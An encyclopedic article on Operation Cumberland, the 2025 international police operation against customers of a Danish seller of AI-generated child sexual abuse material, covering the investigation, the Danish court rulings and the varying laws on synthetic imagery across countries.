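# Operation Cumberland: the 2025 police operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

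## How the operation worked and what it produced

Operation Cumberland was an international police operation against the customers of a man in Denmark who, according to police, made child sexual abuse material entirely with artificial intelligence (AI) and sold access to it online. Danish police led the operation, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated it. Most of the arrests took place on 26 February 2025. Europol announced them two days later and described the case as one of the first to involve AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its statement was nearly identical to Albanian Daily News' *25 Arrested in Global Hit Against AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025).

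Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that sexually depict a person under 18. Some statutes still call it "child pornography", a term many police forces avoid because it suggests that the child consented. Offenders can use AI to make such material in two ways. They can sexualise a photograph of a real child, who is then a victim police may be able to find. They can also generate the whole scene, so that the image depicts no identifiable real child. Operation Cumberland concerned this second kind, known as fully AI-generated material. Europol and New Zealand Police (2025) both stated that the images depicted no real victim.

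Investigators often cannot tell at first whether a picture is an altered photograph of a real child or entirely generated. Only the altered photograph gives them a child to look for, but they may not learn which kind they have until they have spent time searching. The Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) quotes an officer who said that real and artificial children were becoming harder to tell apart, and who worried that generated images divert investigators from children in actual danger. Police wording does not yet fully account for generated images. The same release ends with a standing note to journalists that every photograph or video records the real abuse of a child, although the officer explains earlier that the children in this case are not real.

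### What Europol does and what it leaves to national police

Europol collects information from police forces, compares it, passes it on and helps the forces act together. Its officers cannot arrest anyone, search a house or bring a charge, because the EU treaties reserve coercive measures for national authorities. In Operation Cumberland, Europol's European Cybercrime Centre supplied intelligence and analysis to national investigators and helped them exchange information. Europol coordinated the operation with the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce (J-CAT), a standing group of cybercrime officers posted by their own countries to Europol's headquarters in The Hague. Some of these officers come from outside the EU, which is useful in an operation that reached Australia, New Zealand, Bosnia and Herzegovina and the United Kingdom.

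Direct action against a suspect was therefore up to the police and prosecutors of the country where the suspect lived, who had to open their own investigation, obtain their own warrants and find an offence in their own criminal law. Europol complained that many countries had no legislation on AI-generated material, so the same purchase could lead to a charge in one country but not in another.

### From one seller to 273 subscribers

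According to *Årsberetning 2025*, the annual report of the Danish National Special Crime Unit (NSK), the investigation began in autumn 2023, when the unit learned through international police cooperation that an anonymous online profile was producing AI-generated CSAM and had sold it to buyers in several parts of the world. NSK passed the information to the East Jutland police, who arrested a man from Randers that November.

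Europol's statement dates the arrest of its "main suspect", an unnamed Danish national, to November 2024, a year after the Danish date, which is almost certainly correct. NSK describes the international operation as an offshoot of the Randers case, and the district court's judgment in that case, Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), concerns images that the defendant possessed on 15 November 2023. The court received the indictment on 21 November 2024, and Europol may have mistaken the month of the indictment for the month of the arrest.

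The correction means that police took fifteen months to get from the seller to his customers around the world, rather than the roughly three months implied by Europol's dates. The Danish district court had also convicted the seller on 8 January 2025, seven weeks before the arrests abroad. That conviction was not final, and Europol still called him the main suspect in February.

Each of his customers had made what Europol called a "symbolic online payment" for a password to his platform. The Australian Federal Police reported that Danish police identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries and alerted the authorities there. In Australia the alert went to the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, a national hub that the federal police lead. The centre investigated the allegation that two men in Australia had subscribed, and worked with federal officers in New South Wales and Queensland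 to gather evidence. Officers then searched both men's homes under warrant in the last week of February.

When police in different countries act on the same day, suspects have less time to hear about the case and wipe their devices. Europol said that most of the February arrests took place on the 26th, though Australian police charged one of their two suspects the day before. Customers who had followed the Danish proceedings or noticed that the seller had gone quiet might have had much longer to prepare.

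### How a payment leads to a name

Payments can help identify people who hide behind usernames, because they usually go through a company that knows who its customers are. The clearest public example from Operation Cumberland comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*, a short case study of the operation, describes how Europol sent information to the cybercrime unit of the interior ministry of Republika Srpska, one of the country's two entities. The unit identified a man in Banja Luka, arrested him, searched places linked to him and seized evidence. It found that he had accessed the platform, which took subscription payments through an online payment service.

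Investigators can use such records to identify a customer. The seller's account shows the date and amount of each incoming payment, along with an identifier for the payer, such as an email address. The payment company can match that identifier to an account, and to the name, address and bank card behind it. Investigators can then compare the time of the payment with the time the platform gave out a password or somebody logged in. This is the general procedure, as Danish police have not published how they obtained all 273 names. The Bosnian case is the only one in which an official account confirms that payments played a part.

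The legal powers for such steps come from national law, but many countries have modelled theirs on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that is also open to states outside Europe. It requires its parties to give investigators certain powers over electronic evidence and to help one another use them. The Council of Europe matched the Bosnian case to the following articles.

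| Step | Articles | What the power allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stop records from disappearing | 16 and 17 (preservation) | Investigators order a company to keep specified data, and to disclose enough traffic data to show the path of a communication |
| Connect a payment or an account to a person | 18 (production order) | Investigators require a company to hand over subscriber, account or transaction data |
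| Examine the suspect's devices | 19 (search and seizure) | Police search computers and storage media, and seize or copy what they hold |
| Obtain evidence from another country | 25 and 31 (mutual assistance) | One state asks another to search for, secure or disclose data on its territory |

Preservation orders matter because companies routinely delete old records. Fifteen months passed between the seller's arrest and the raids, so some of the evidence could have been lost before anyone had a formal request ready. Police can use Europol's channels to tell their colleagues in Banja Luka whom to look at, but a court may want the underlying records to arrive through mutual assistance, in which one state makes a formal request to another.

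The Council of Europe's matching of powers to tasks is partly inference. It says the identification "required" production orders, which investigators "potentially" combined with preservation measures, but it cites no particular order or request. Its account is reliable on which power suits which task, but it does not establish that Bosnian or Danish police used each of them.

A payment record shows that someone used a certain account to pay for access, but not who made the payment or whether that person viewed or kept any images. Police therefore needed to search houses. The Australian charges, which concern possession of and access to CSAM, followed searches in which police say they found such material on phones and other devices.

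### The first results, and why the counts differ

Europol reported 273 suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized items, which the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* specified as electronic devices. That is about five devices per search. If all 25 people arrested were among the 273 suspects, police had arrested roughly one suspect in eleven by the end of February. The figures do not include convictions, and "suspect" here means little more than a person Danish police had identified as a subscriber.

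It is less clear what the suspects allegedly did than how many there were. Europol described them as part of a criminal group that distributed the images. Ara's *Twenty-five arrested in world's first crackdown on AI-generated child abuse images* described all 273 as having produced and distributed them. But of the two police forces that gave the most detail, NSK calls the 273 buyers and the Australian police call them subscribers. The Australian police also say they do not believe their two suspects know each other. Some customers may have passed images on, and New Zealand Police spoke of tracking people who distributed the material. Still, "customers" is the safer word for the group as a whole. Neither Australian faces a distribution charge, and the man in Banja Luka came to police attention as a user of the platform.

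The BBC's report gives the number of suspects as 272 instead of 273. This is more likely to be an early figure or a mistake than a count that leaves out the main suspect, since NSK and the Australian police both count 273 buyers without the seller. NSK also says that police identified the 273 "across Europe", which cannot be literally true because the total includes two men in Australia.

Sources differ on how many countries took part. Europol reported that authorities from 19 countries were involved, and Candid.Technology's *AI-generated CSAM* (2025) names them. That list includes Denmark, so reports of "18 other countries" besides Denmark match Europol's count. The Council of Europe wrote of "over 20 law enforcement agencies", but one country can contribute several agencies. The Council's own list has 20 countries, the same 19 plus Canada, though its account later refers to more than 20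 jurisdictions.

New Zealand Police gave the highest number of countries, reporting 25 simultaneous arrests across 21 countries. No published list of participants reaches 21, and the claim cannot be right as written, because police said in the same statement that they had arrested nobody in New Zealand. They probably confused the countries that took part with those that made arrests. The best figure for participation at the time of the announcement is 19, with Canada as a possible twentieth.

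### What became of the customers

Deccan Herald's *Two dozen arrested in international swoop* (2025) reported that Europol did not say where the 25 arrests took place. Details of individual cases come from national statements, of which Australia's are the fullest. Australian federal police charged a 31-year-old man in Queensland with four counts of possessing child abuse material that he had accessed or obtained through a "carriage service", the Australian legal term for a telecommunications network such as the internet. They charged a 38-year-old man in New South Wales with one count of the same offence and one count of using a carriage service to access such material. Each offence carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. Both men received bail. No later outcome for either man appears in the public record, so the charges remain allegations.

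Police in Bosnia and Herzegovina made one arrest. The Council of Europe wrote that the police would send the district prosecutor in Banja Luka a criminal report for exploiting children for pornography. Police use such a report to ask the prosecutor to take up a case, before any decision on charges. Ara reported two arrests in Spain. New Zealand's specialist team on online child exploitation had made no arrests by 1 March 2025 and was still investigating.

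These countries account for five of the 25 arrests, and the exact charges are on public record only in the two Australian cases. Europol and the Australian police both expected more arrests in the following weeks. If more followed, nobody has published a count. *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Riehle, 2025) still gave the total as 25 in late March. NSK, which led the operation, gives the same total in its annual report for 2025, written after the year had ended and while the seller's appeal to the Supreme Court was pending. The unit had good reason to report a higher number if it had one.

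By late 2026 neither Europol nor Danish police had published a final tally of arrests, charges or convictions. The seller's conviction is the only one firmly linked to the operation, and his prosecution had begun before the international arrests. No public source links a customer's conviction to the operation. Courts may still have convicted customers without the link becoming public, since many police forces do not announce the end of a case and local court reports may not mention Denmark or Europol. Other people have been prosecuted for AI-generated CSAM since February 2025, but without a documented link their cases cannot be counted as results of Operation Cumberland.

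### The campaign aimed at buyers

In addition to the arrests, Europol announced an online campaign, due to start within days, to warn people about the consequences of using AI for illegal purposes. The campaign was to reach buyers of illegal material through online messages, social media, warning letters and "knock-and-talks". Janofsky, in *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests*, explained that in a knock-and-talk, officers knock on a suspect's door and ask to search the premises. Europol listed these visits alongside the letters under prevention, so officers may have meant them as much to warn as to gather evidence. The agency also mentioned support for people who wanted help.

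There were practical reasons for such methods. Some 248 of the 273 suspects were still free after the first wave of arrests. Police lacked the staff to search every home at once, and in some countries the law did not clearly make the purchase a crime. Letters are cheap, and police can send them without charging anyone. The recipient learns that his payment was not anonymous, which may well be what is most likely to deter him from making another.

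It is unknown whether it did so. Europol has not published the number of letters or visits, or any measure of what the recipients did next, and NSK's account of the operation covers the arrests but does not mention the campaign. A count of letters would not be enough, because a buyer who leaves one platform after a warning may go to another. Police could tell whether buyers had stopped or moved only by following the same people over time.

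## The Danish platform and the Randers case

Europol, as reported by the BBC, said little about the main suspect's platform beyond the "symbolic" payment for a password. It did not give the price, the number of images or the period in which he sold them. Those details come from the Randers case, in which Danish prosecutors charged a man from the East Jutland town with making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM.

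### Why the main suspect is the Randers defendant

The main suspect in Operation Cumberland and the Randers defendant are the same man, although Europol did not mention Randers when it announced the arrests and the Danish judgments do not mention the operation. The link comes from NSK's annual report, which describes an international operation against the Randers man's buyers. It does not name the operation, but its totals of buyers and arrests match Europol's for Operation Cumberland, which the Council of Europe says NSK led. It is hardly possible that NSK led two such operations against the customers of two Danish sellers with identical results.

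Europol's later date for the arrest is the only real obstacle, and the court papers contain further signs that it is wrong. The possession charge covers images the man had at an address in Randers at about 3.15 p.m. on 15 November 2023, which looks like the time of a police search. The period of paid distribution in the indictment ends on the same day, and the police case number ends in 23, probably for the year. NSK gives the man's age at his arrest as 29, which fits Europol's date better, because by the birth date in the judgment he was 28 in November 2023. But he was 29 when the district court convicted him, so NSK may have taken his age from the trial.

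### What he made and sold

The defendant admitted the facts but pleaded not guilty, so the main dispute was whether they amounted to a crime. The district court, Retten i Randers (2025), found that he had possessed 36,209 images, which he had made with AI on his own computer. Danish prosecutors sort CSAM into three categories, with category 3 the most severe. The court accepted their count of 23,533 images in category 1, 12,563 in category 2 and 113 in category 3.

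The total is a count of files and may be well above the number of different images. The officer who reviewed the seized devices removed pictures that were obviously fake but left duplicates in, because under an earlier high court ruling they did not affect the sentence. The defendant said a large share of the files were duplicates. On appeal, the Western High Court (Vestre Landsret), which hears appeals from district courts in Jutland, accepted that there were a good many duplicates.

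None of the images matched material that police had registered as illegal in earlier cases. The officer believed that the defendant had generated all of them, though he could not rule out that some were photographs of real people. Europol's statement that the material depicted no real victim was therefore somewhat firmer than the police evidence in court.

The defendant told the district court that he had set up his own website because other sites had excluded him over the nature of his images. He also distributed them through a chat channel and, from 18 March to 15 November 2023, through a paid subscription. Subscribers got access to online storage, which the password probably opened. Police could not establish how many images subscribers had downloaded, and the indictment lists the number of images he sold as unknown.

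He earned at least 3,329 euros, or about 25,000 Danish kroner. That is roughly 12 euros over eight months for each of the 273 subscribers police later identified, which fits Europol's description of the payment as "symbolic". The true average may be higher, because the court based its figure on his own account and treated it as a minimum. The court confiscated the 25,000 kroner, a phone, two computers and a hard disk.

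Although the income was small, the district court described the distribution as very extensive and organised, with the defendant as its principal figure. The high court agreed that there were "particularly aggravating circumstances", a legal term for the more serious form of the offence. It cited the nature and number of the images and the systematic or organised way he had spread them. According to NSK, he was the first person in Denmark convicted of making and distributing such material with AI.

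### Section 235 and the realism test

The defendant's first argument was that the images were lawful because section 235 of the Danish Criminal Code, the provision on sexual material depicting persons under 18, did not cover artificial images that were not based on real people. He told the district court that he had given an AI model written descriptions of what he wanted, and said that there is not really a victim if the child does not exist.

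The courts answered this from the history of the provision. The wording that applied to him came from an act of 2 April 2003 that implemented a protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and an EU decision on the sexual exploitation of children. The act extended section 235 to "fictitious child pornography". Its preparatory works, the official explanations that accompany a bill, gave the example of computer-made images that look exactly like photographs, including realistic images of children who do not exist. The Ministry of Justice further clarified what the section covered in 2009, in answers to a parliamentary committee. The justice minister also addressed this when parliament debated a proposal to ban animated child pornography.

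The district court drew a realism test from these papers. Section 235 covered a fictitious image if it was a realistic depiction that looked the same, or nearly the same, as a photograph, whether or not the child existed. The high court adopted this test for the same reasons.

Applying it was easy in this case. The defendant and the prosecution agreed that his images looked like photographs, and the judges viewed a representative selection. The reviewing officer had already removed the pictures with obvious signs of manipulation. The courts therefore had no borderline image to rule on, and the case gives little guidance on how many visible flaws an image could have before it fell outside the provision.

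Under this test, two images could show the same thing, and only the one without visible errors would be criminal. This follows from a rule written in 2003 to separate photograph-like images from drawings and cartoons, when lawmakers could hardly have foreseen today's image generators. The 2025 amendment relaxed the requirement, but it came too late to apply to images from 2023.

### Whether the law was clear enough

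By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the defence was relying on the principle of legality, under which nobody may be punished for an act that the law did not clearly make criminal when it was done. The defence lawyer explained the argument in *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026), an article that the Danish tabloid B.T. published on the morning of the ruling. Section 235 prohibits sexual "reproductions or the like of persons under 18" (in Danish, *gengivelser eller lignende af personer under 18 år*). The lawyer argued that those words do not cover an AI-generated depiction of somebody who merely looks like a child.

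The lawyer conceded that the preparatory works showed an intention to make such material illegal, but argued that people must also be able to read the prohibition in the law itself, and that here they could not. Few citizens look up the explanatory notes to a twenty-year-old bill. The concession strengthened his argument, because the defence no longer had to dispute what parliament had wanted in 2003, only whether parliament had put it into the statute.

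The wording of the statute can support either reading. A "reproduction" suggests an original, and "persons under 18" most naturally means people who exist and have an age, which favours the defence. But *gengivelse* can also mean a representation, which can show an imaginary person, and the words "or the like" widen the provision further. The preparatory works settled that parliament had intended the prosecution's reading, so a court would have had to ignore them to accept the defence argument.

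The Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 15 October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Højesteret straffer kunstigt overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026). Five judges heard the case, the court's first on artificially made CSAM. They had to decide whether making the images broke the Criminal Code or whether the law was too unclear for a conviction. The ruling came almost twenty months after the arrests abroad, so police in other countries had acted against the customers while the seller was still contesting whether his part was a crime.

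The minister who presented the 2025 amendment to the Danish parliament, Folketinget, said that the existing law required material to look approximately like a photograph. The amendment would also cover material that looks realistic as a whole, even if a viewer can tell that a computer made it. On this account, photograph-like images were already illegal and the amendment added less convincing ones, which matches the test the lower courts applied. The amendment might still seem to help the defence, since parliament would have had no need to change the law if it already covered these images. B.T.'s article from the morning of the ruling gives that reading some support, because it says that the amendment made AI-generated material "now also" punishable if it is lifelike.

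### What the defendant believed

The defendant also said he had thought the images were legal. He said he had read somewhere in the summer of 2022 that photorealistic material was illegal, but had assumed that this applied only to real children. He thought the 2003 change concerned deepfakes, meaning altered pictures of real people. He said two Wikipedia articles had confirmed his view.

The district court was not persuaded, because both articles dealt with cartoons, whereas his images looked like photographs. His chat messages also counted against him. In April 2023 he wrote that he did not think police in his country would care, but that they would at least detain him and put him on a watch list if he showed them the images. On 1 July he wrote, "in 12 months i'm in jail anyway so". The court found that he had at least thought the images might be illegal, accepted that possibility and carried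 on, which is known in law as conditional intent.

The messages are not conclusive. The first suggests that he expected little interest from the police, which is partly in his favour, and the second may have been a joke. But the finding did not require him to be sure that he was breaking the law, and he had good reason to suspect it. He had read that photorealistic material was illegal, found that other websites would not host his pictures, and then written about going to jail.

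The high court reached the same result with shorter reasoning. The defendant knew that he possessed and distributed sexual material depicting persons under 18, and that was enough for intent. His belief about the law could affect only the sentence. Danish judges can treat an excusable mistake about the law as a mitigating circumstance, but the court found that his was not excusable. It also refused his request to waive the punishment.

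This reasoning depends less on how one reads a few chat messages. It does depend on the realism test, because the defendant "knew" that his images showed persons under 18 only if imaginary children count as persons. Once the courts had decided that they did, his defence that he lacked intent had little support.

### The claim that the images kept others from real abuse material

The defendant argued for a milder sentence on the ground that he had wanted to keep paedophiles away from real abuse material. The district court said there was no evidence that fictitious material has this effect, or that it does not instead encourage people to seek out real material. He had cited an undated study, but the court found that it did not fully support his argument.

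The defendant asked for a lower sentence on the grounds that such images prevent abuse. He could not show that they do, so the court did not need to decide whether they prevent abuse or encourage it. The court had also found that he distributed the images partly for profit. A person can sell something and still believe that it does good, but the subscription payments made it harder to present the whole enterprise as prevention.

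### Training data and the first sentence

The defendant did better on the question of how the AI models had been trained. According to Politiken's *Højesteret straffer ai-genereret overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026), the prosecutor told the district court that real children were behind the models, because their developers had trained them on pictures of abused children. If that was true, the claim that there was no victim would fail even for an image of an imaginary child, since the model could produce it only because someone had abused real children and recorded it.

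The district court found that the evidence did not establish this, although some of the defendant's own messages suggested it. In June 2023 he had written that some people in the chat used models trained on real abuse material, and that the training data of a widely used model probably included illegal images. The court quoted these messages when it considered his intent, but they could show only what he believed or had heard, not what the models he used had been trained on. An officer later told the high court that he could not say for certain whether real children had been involved in generating the images.

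The district court gave the defendant 15 months in prison and suspended 12 of them, with 200 hours of community service, two years' probation, supervision and treatment. It said it had given "significant" weight to the lack of proof of a link to real abuse material. It cited this, together with what he had said about such material, as a particular reason for suspending part of the sentence. His confession and cooperation with the police counted for less because he disputed that he had committed a crime, so the court still had to hold a full trial.

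This approach would have been difficult to apply in later cases. To obtain a full prison sentence, prosecutors would have had to trace each model's training data, and the people who build and share such models may not leave reliable records of that data. The approach could also have favoured sellers who knew nothing about a model's origins over those who had asked.

### How the appeals changed the sentence

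Both sides appealed. The defendant wanted an acquittal and the prosecution a longer sentence.

| Court | Date | Prison sentence | Part to be served | Effect of the images being fictitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District court | 8 January 2025 | 15 months | 3 months | With no proof of real abuse material in the training data, a main reason to suspend 12 months |
| Western High Court | 12 June 2025 | 18 months | All | Not enough to suspend any part, by five votes to one |
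| Supreme Court | 15 October 2026 | 18 months, upheld | All | None |

The high court added three months to the sentence, but the time the defendant had to serve rose from three months to eighteen. The court emphasised the large number of images, the 113 in category 3, and the organised distribution, some of it for profit. Five of the six professional and lay judges saw no grounds for suspending any of the sentence, even though the images were fictitious. The sixth agreed with the district court's reasons and would have suspended 15 of the 18 months, with community service.

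NSK later wrote that the high court had treated AI-generated material the same as material showing real abuse, which goes a little further than the judgment. The majority said that the fictitious nature of the images did not justify a suspended sentence in this case, but did not say whether it could justify a shorter sentence.

The Supreme Court answered that question. According to the court's summary, quoted in Politiken, judges must disregard whether the persons shown are presumably fictitious when they set the sentence for possessing and distributing sexual material with persons under 18. Defendants can therefore no longer ask for a lower sentence on the grounds that the child does not exist, and prosecutors can ask for the usual punishment without proving that a model was trained on real abuse material.

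The number of images, their category and how the defendant spread them can still make a sentence longer or shorter. The effect on a sentence is less certain if prosecutors prove that a seller knowingly used a model trained on real abuse material. The passage from the summary concerns the people who appear in the images, who may not be the children in the training data. A future court could treat the abuse of those children as a separate reason for a harsher sentence without departing from that passage.

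## What the criminal law covered and where it had gaps

Gaps in the criminal law in early 2025 varied from country to country, and some had little bearing on people who paid for images. The BBC quoted Europol as saying that a lack of national legislation made Operation Cumberland "exceptionally challenging for investigators". But Danish courts convicted the seller under a provision that parliament had widened in 2003, and police in Australia and New Zealand said their existing laws also applied.

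### Europol's claim about missing laws

Europol did not name any country that lacked an offence or describe any investigation that had failed for that reason. Riehle repeated the claim a month later in a European criminal law journal, also without examples. *Europol strikes major blow against creators of AI-generated child porn*, a report on the German technology site heise online, stated instead that the countries concerned had no case law yet. This may be a translation error, but it fits Denmark better than Europol's wording does, because Denmark had an offence but no earlier conviction for making and distributing such images with AI when police arrested the seller.

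Three of the participating countries had laws in February 2025 that covered fully AI-generated material, each by a different route.

| Country | Law in force | What brings a synthetic image within it |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Section 235 of the Criminal Code | It looks the same, or nearly the same, as a photograph |
| Australia | Sections 474.22 and 474.22A of the federal Criminal Code | It depicts the abuse of someone under 18, "real" or not |
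| New Zealand | Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act | It tends to promote or support the sexual exploitation of children |

In Denmark, whether an image is legal depends on how it looks; in Australia, on whom it shows; and in New Zealand, on what it tends to encourage. An AI-generated image with obvious errors might therefore have been legal in Denmark but criminal in New Zealand.

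The evidence is stronger for Denmark than for Australia and New Zealand. Danish courts confirmed their reading of section 235 at three levels, whereas the evidence for the other two countries is what the Australian Federal Police and New Zealand Police said about their own laws. The Australian charges do not confirm the police account, because police have not said whether the material they allegedly found on the two men's devices was generated, real or both. Still, neither force described the law as an obstacle, and police in Republika Srpska also relied on an existing offence.

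This evidence covers only four of the 19 countries, so the other 15 may have lacked adequate laws. Europol may also have meant that few countries had laws written specifically for AI, which would be a fair complaint if investigators had to ask prosecutors in each country whether an older offence applied. But if Europol meant that the countries involved had no law to use, it was wrong about at least Denmark, and probably about all four.

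The number of arrests does not show where the law had gaps. No source reports that a suspect stayed free because the law did not cover their conduct, and New Zealand Police at first arrested nobody even though they said their law applied. Police may not arrest a suspect because they are still gathering evidence, or because their only evidence is a payment.

### What the international rules required

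*Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011), the main EU rule on the subject, already required eleven EU members among the 19 countries on heise online's list to punish offences involving realistic synthetic images. It did not bind Denmark, which led the operation, because Denmark stays out of this area of EU law under a protocol to the treaties. Danish courts reached a similar result from national law.

The directive's definition of "child pornography" covers material that depicts a child, material that depicts any person who appears to be a child, and "realistic images" of a child. It does not expressly include realistic images of imaginary children. But the "realistic images" category would add little if it required a real child, since the definition already covers depictions of real children. The directive also does not define "realistic", so national courts could set different thresholds.

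Member states must set a maximum prison sentence of at least one year for acquiring, possessing or knowingly accessing the material, two years for distributing or offering it, and three years for producing it. The access offence can apply to customers who looked at images online without saving them. To commit it, a person must intend to enter a site where such material is available and know that it is there. According to the directive's preamble, a court may infer that intent from the use of a paid service, so a payment for a password could be evidence of intent as well as of identity.

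An EU directive requires governments to make their national law meet its terms. Prosecutors need a national statute to charge anyone, so a state that had implemented the directive badly could have a gap in its criminal law despite its EU obligations.

Countries outside the EU may have a similar duty under Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), or Budapest Convention, which is also the basis for many of the investigative powers used to trace customers. Article 9 requires states to punish offering, distributing, procuring and possessing child pornography through computer systems, as well as producing it for distribution. Its definition of child pornography also includes "realistic images representing a minor".

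The same article lets a state reserve the right not to apply, in whole or in part, the rules on procuring and possession, the category of persons who appear to be minors, or the category of realistic images. A country could therefore join the convention with no duty to punish fully AI-generated material, or with a duty to punish sellers but not buyers. A country that makes a reservation may still punish the conduct under its own law.

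In June 2026 the committees that oversee the Budapest Convention and the Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on protecting children from sexual exploitation, addressed AI together for the first time. The Council of Europe's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) summarises their position that the existing provisions are technology-neutral and cover fully synthetic images of children who do not exist. This is a sound reading of Article 9 of the Budapest Convention, which applies regardless of how an image was made. But the summary does not mention reservations, so readers could wrongly assume that all 82 parties to that convention have the same duty.

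### Four kinds of gap

**Some legal definitions require a real child.** Before 1996, US federal law defined child pornography as images made using actual minors, according to the federal appeals court opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). Such a definition excludes fully AI-generated images, however convincing they look. It may also make genuine photographs harder to prosecute, because prosecutors have to prove that the child exists.

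**Realism tests.** Section 235 contained a realism test in early 2025, and the EU directive has a less exact one in its term "realistic images". Such tests do little to protect sellers of high-quality material, but police with a mixed collection may have to sort the pictures by quality before they know how many are illegal.

Article 5(8) of the directive lets member states decide whether to punish someone who produces realistic images and keeps them solely for private use. This exception applies only if the producer did not use pornographic material showing real children, or people who appear to be children, to make the images, and if there is no risk that the images will spread. Similarly, the Budapest Convention's production offence applies only to material made for distribution.

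The directive's exception would not have covered the seller, because he sold his images, or his customers, because they had not produced what they bought. The condition about source material is harder to apply to AI. Lawmakers wrote it in 2011 and did not specify whether training a model on real abuse images counts as using them to produce each picture the model later generates. If it does, a person who made images at home could lose the exception because of training data he had never seen.

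Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires states to punish people who make or supply computer programs designed mainly for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems, if they intend the programs to be used for those crimes. The list does not include child pornography, so the convention does not require an offence of supplying an AI model built to generate CSAM. The 2011 directive has no such offence either. A draft of its replacement on EU Monitor marks instructions for committing child sexual abuse as a new category of prohibited material.

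Some suppliers could still be prosecuted. Both the directive and the convention require states to punish aiding and abetting, so a person who deliberately helps a particular offender make images can be liable as an accomplice. Someone who publishes a model or a manual for anybody to use is harder to convict, because prosecutors may be unable to connect the publication to a specific crime or prove that the publisher intended one. This gap probably made little difference to the customers in Operation Cumberland, whom police suspected of paying for finished images.

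### The United States as a contrast

The United States is not on the published lists of participants, but its courts have examined more closely than most whether a state may punish sexual images of children who do not exist. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban on CSAM to computer-generated pictures that appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It had earlier allowed bans on CSAM because making the material involves abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. Images produced without any child lacked that connection to abuse, so the First Amendment's protection of speech covered them unless they were obscene.

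Obscenity is a narrow category in American law. It roughly means material that appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. In 2003, Congress created an offence covering obscene depictions of minors and specified that the minor need not exist.

In the Anderegg case, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man under the 2003 law with producing and distributing obscene AI-generated images, sending them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision on 25 August 2026, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to possess obscene material at home. The Supreme Court later made an exception for CSAM showing actual children, but the government conceded that the defendant's images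 showed no actual children.

The ruling is narrow. The government had said it would rely only on possession at home, and the court noted that the right to keep obscene material there does not include a right to buy it or receive it from others. An American who paid for a seller's images could therefore still be charged for buying them. The other three charges in the Anderegg case also survived, though the government still has to prove them.

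The judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 precedent to current image generators, and two of the three wrote separately that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, published that November, Calvert (2026) also called on the Court to clarify the law. Until it does, the possession charge fails in the Seventh Circuit, but courts elsewhere in the country can rule differently.

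Colorado's law had a different gap. Prosecutors accused a teenager of using AI in 2023 to turn pictures of three real girls into realistic nude images. The state's Supreme Court ruled on 13 October 2025 that the law at the time did not cover this, as reported in the Denver Gazette's *Colorado justices decide pre-2025 law did not criminalize AI-generated child porn* (2025). The images were not "photographs" under the old statute, and the teenager had not "reproduced" anything. Although the victims were real and identifiable, the statute did not cover the altered pictures because of its wording about how an image was made.

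Colorado and Denmark both amended their statutes in 2025, after the alleged conduct, but their courts drew different conclusions from the amendments. The Colorado judges treated the amendment as a sign that the earlier law had a gap, and rejected the prosecution's argument that it merely clarified existing law. The Danish courts could rely on the preparatory works from 2003, so the later amendment did not show that the seller's images had been legal.

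### The argument over images of no real child

The main objection to these offences is that a fully AI-generated image has no direct victim, so punishing someone for it looks like punishing a thought or a taste. The US Supreme Court has been reluctant to allow such punishment for this reason. The preamble to the EU directive rules out the free speech objection by definition, stating that child pornography "cannot be construed as the expression of an opinion", but a government still has to explain what harm the images do.

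One argument for banning this material is that it makes the sexual abuse of children seem normal. New Zealand Police said that it adds to an ecosystem that "incites and glorifies" abuse, and Europol said that it contributes to the objectification of children. The US government made a similar argument in 2002. The Supreme Court replied that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban, but left open the possibility of one if the government could show a much stronger and more direct link. The government repeated the argument in the Anderegg case, where the appeals court found that it had offered no new evidence.

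The research the judges reviewed did not show such a link. They called their review "nonexhaustive" and its results inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that advises on sentences, found that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in "aggravating conduct", before or at the same time. The figure covers only offenders who were caught, and it cannot show that the images caused the conduct. The commission's 2012 report stated that most research did not find that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. A 2009 psychological study could not determine whether fantasies lead to behaviour, follow from it, or share a cause with it.

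These studies are weak evidence for either side. They predate today's image generators or rely on offenders convicted before those became common, so they provide little evidence about the effect of fully AI-generated material. Even if images do not generally turn viewers into abusers, they might still make people who are already at high risk more likely to abuse.

Grooming is a more concrete concern. Offenders show children sexual images to persuade them that the conduct is ordinary, and the Council of Europe's committees say that perpetrators already use AI-generated material this way. Congress found in 1996 that the risk was the same whether the pictures were real or computer-generated. The appeals court accepted that abusers use obscene images for grooming, but the Supreme Court had ruled that the government could not ban material for adults just because it might reach children. A separate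 offence of sending obscene images to a minor addresses this danger more directly, and that charge survived in the Anderegg case.

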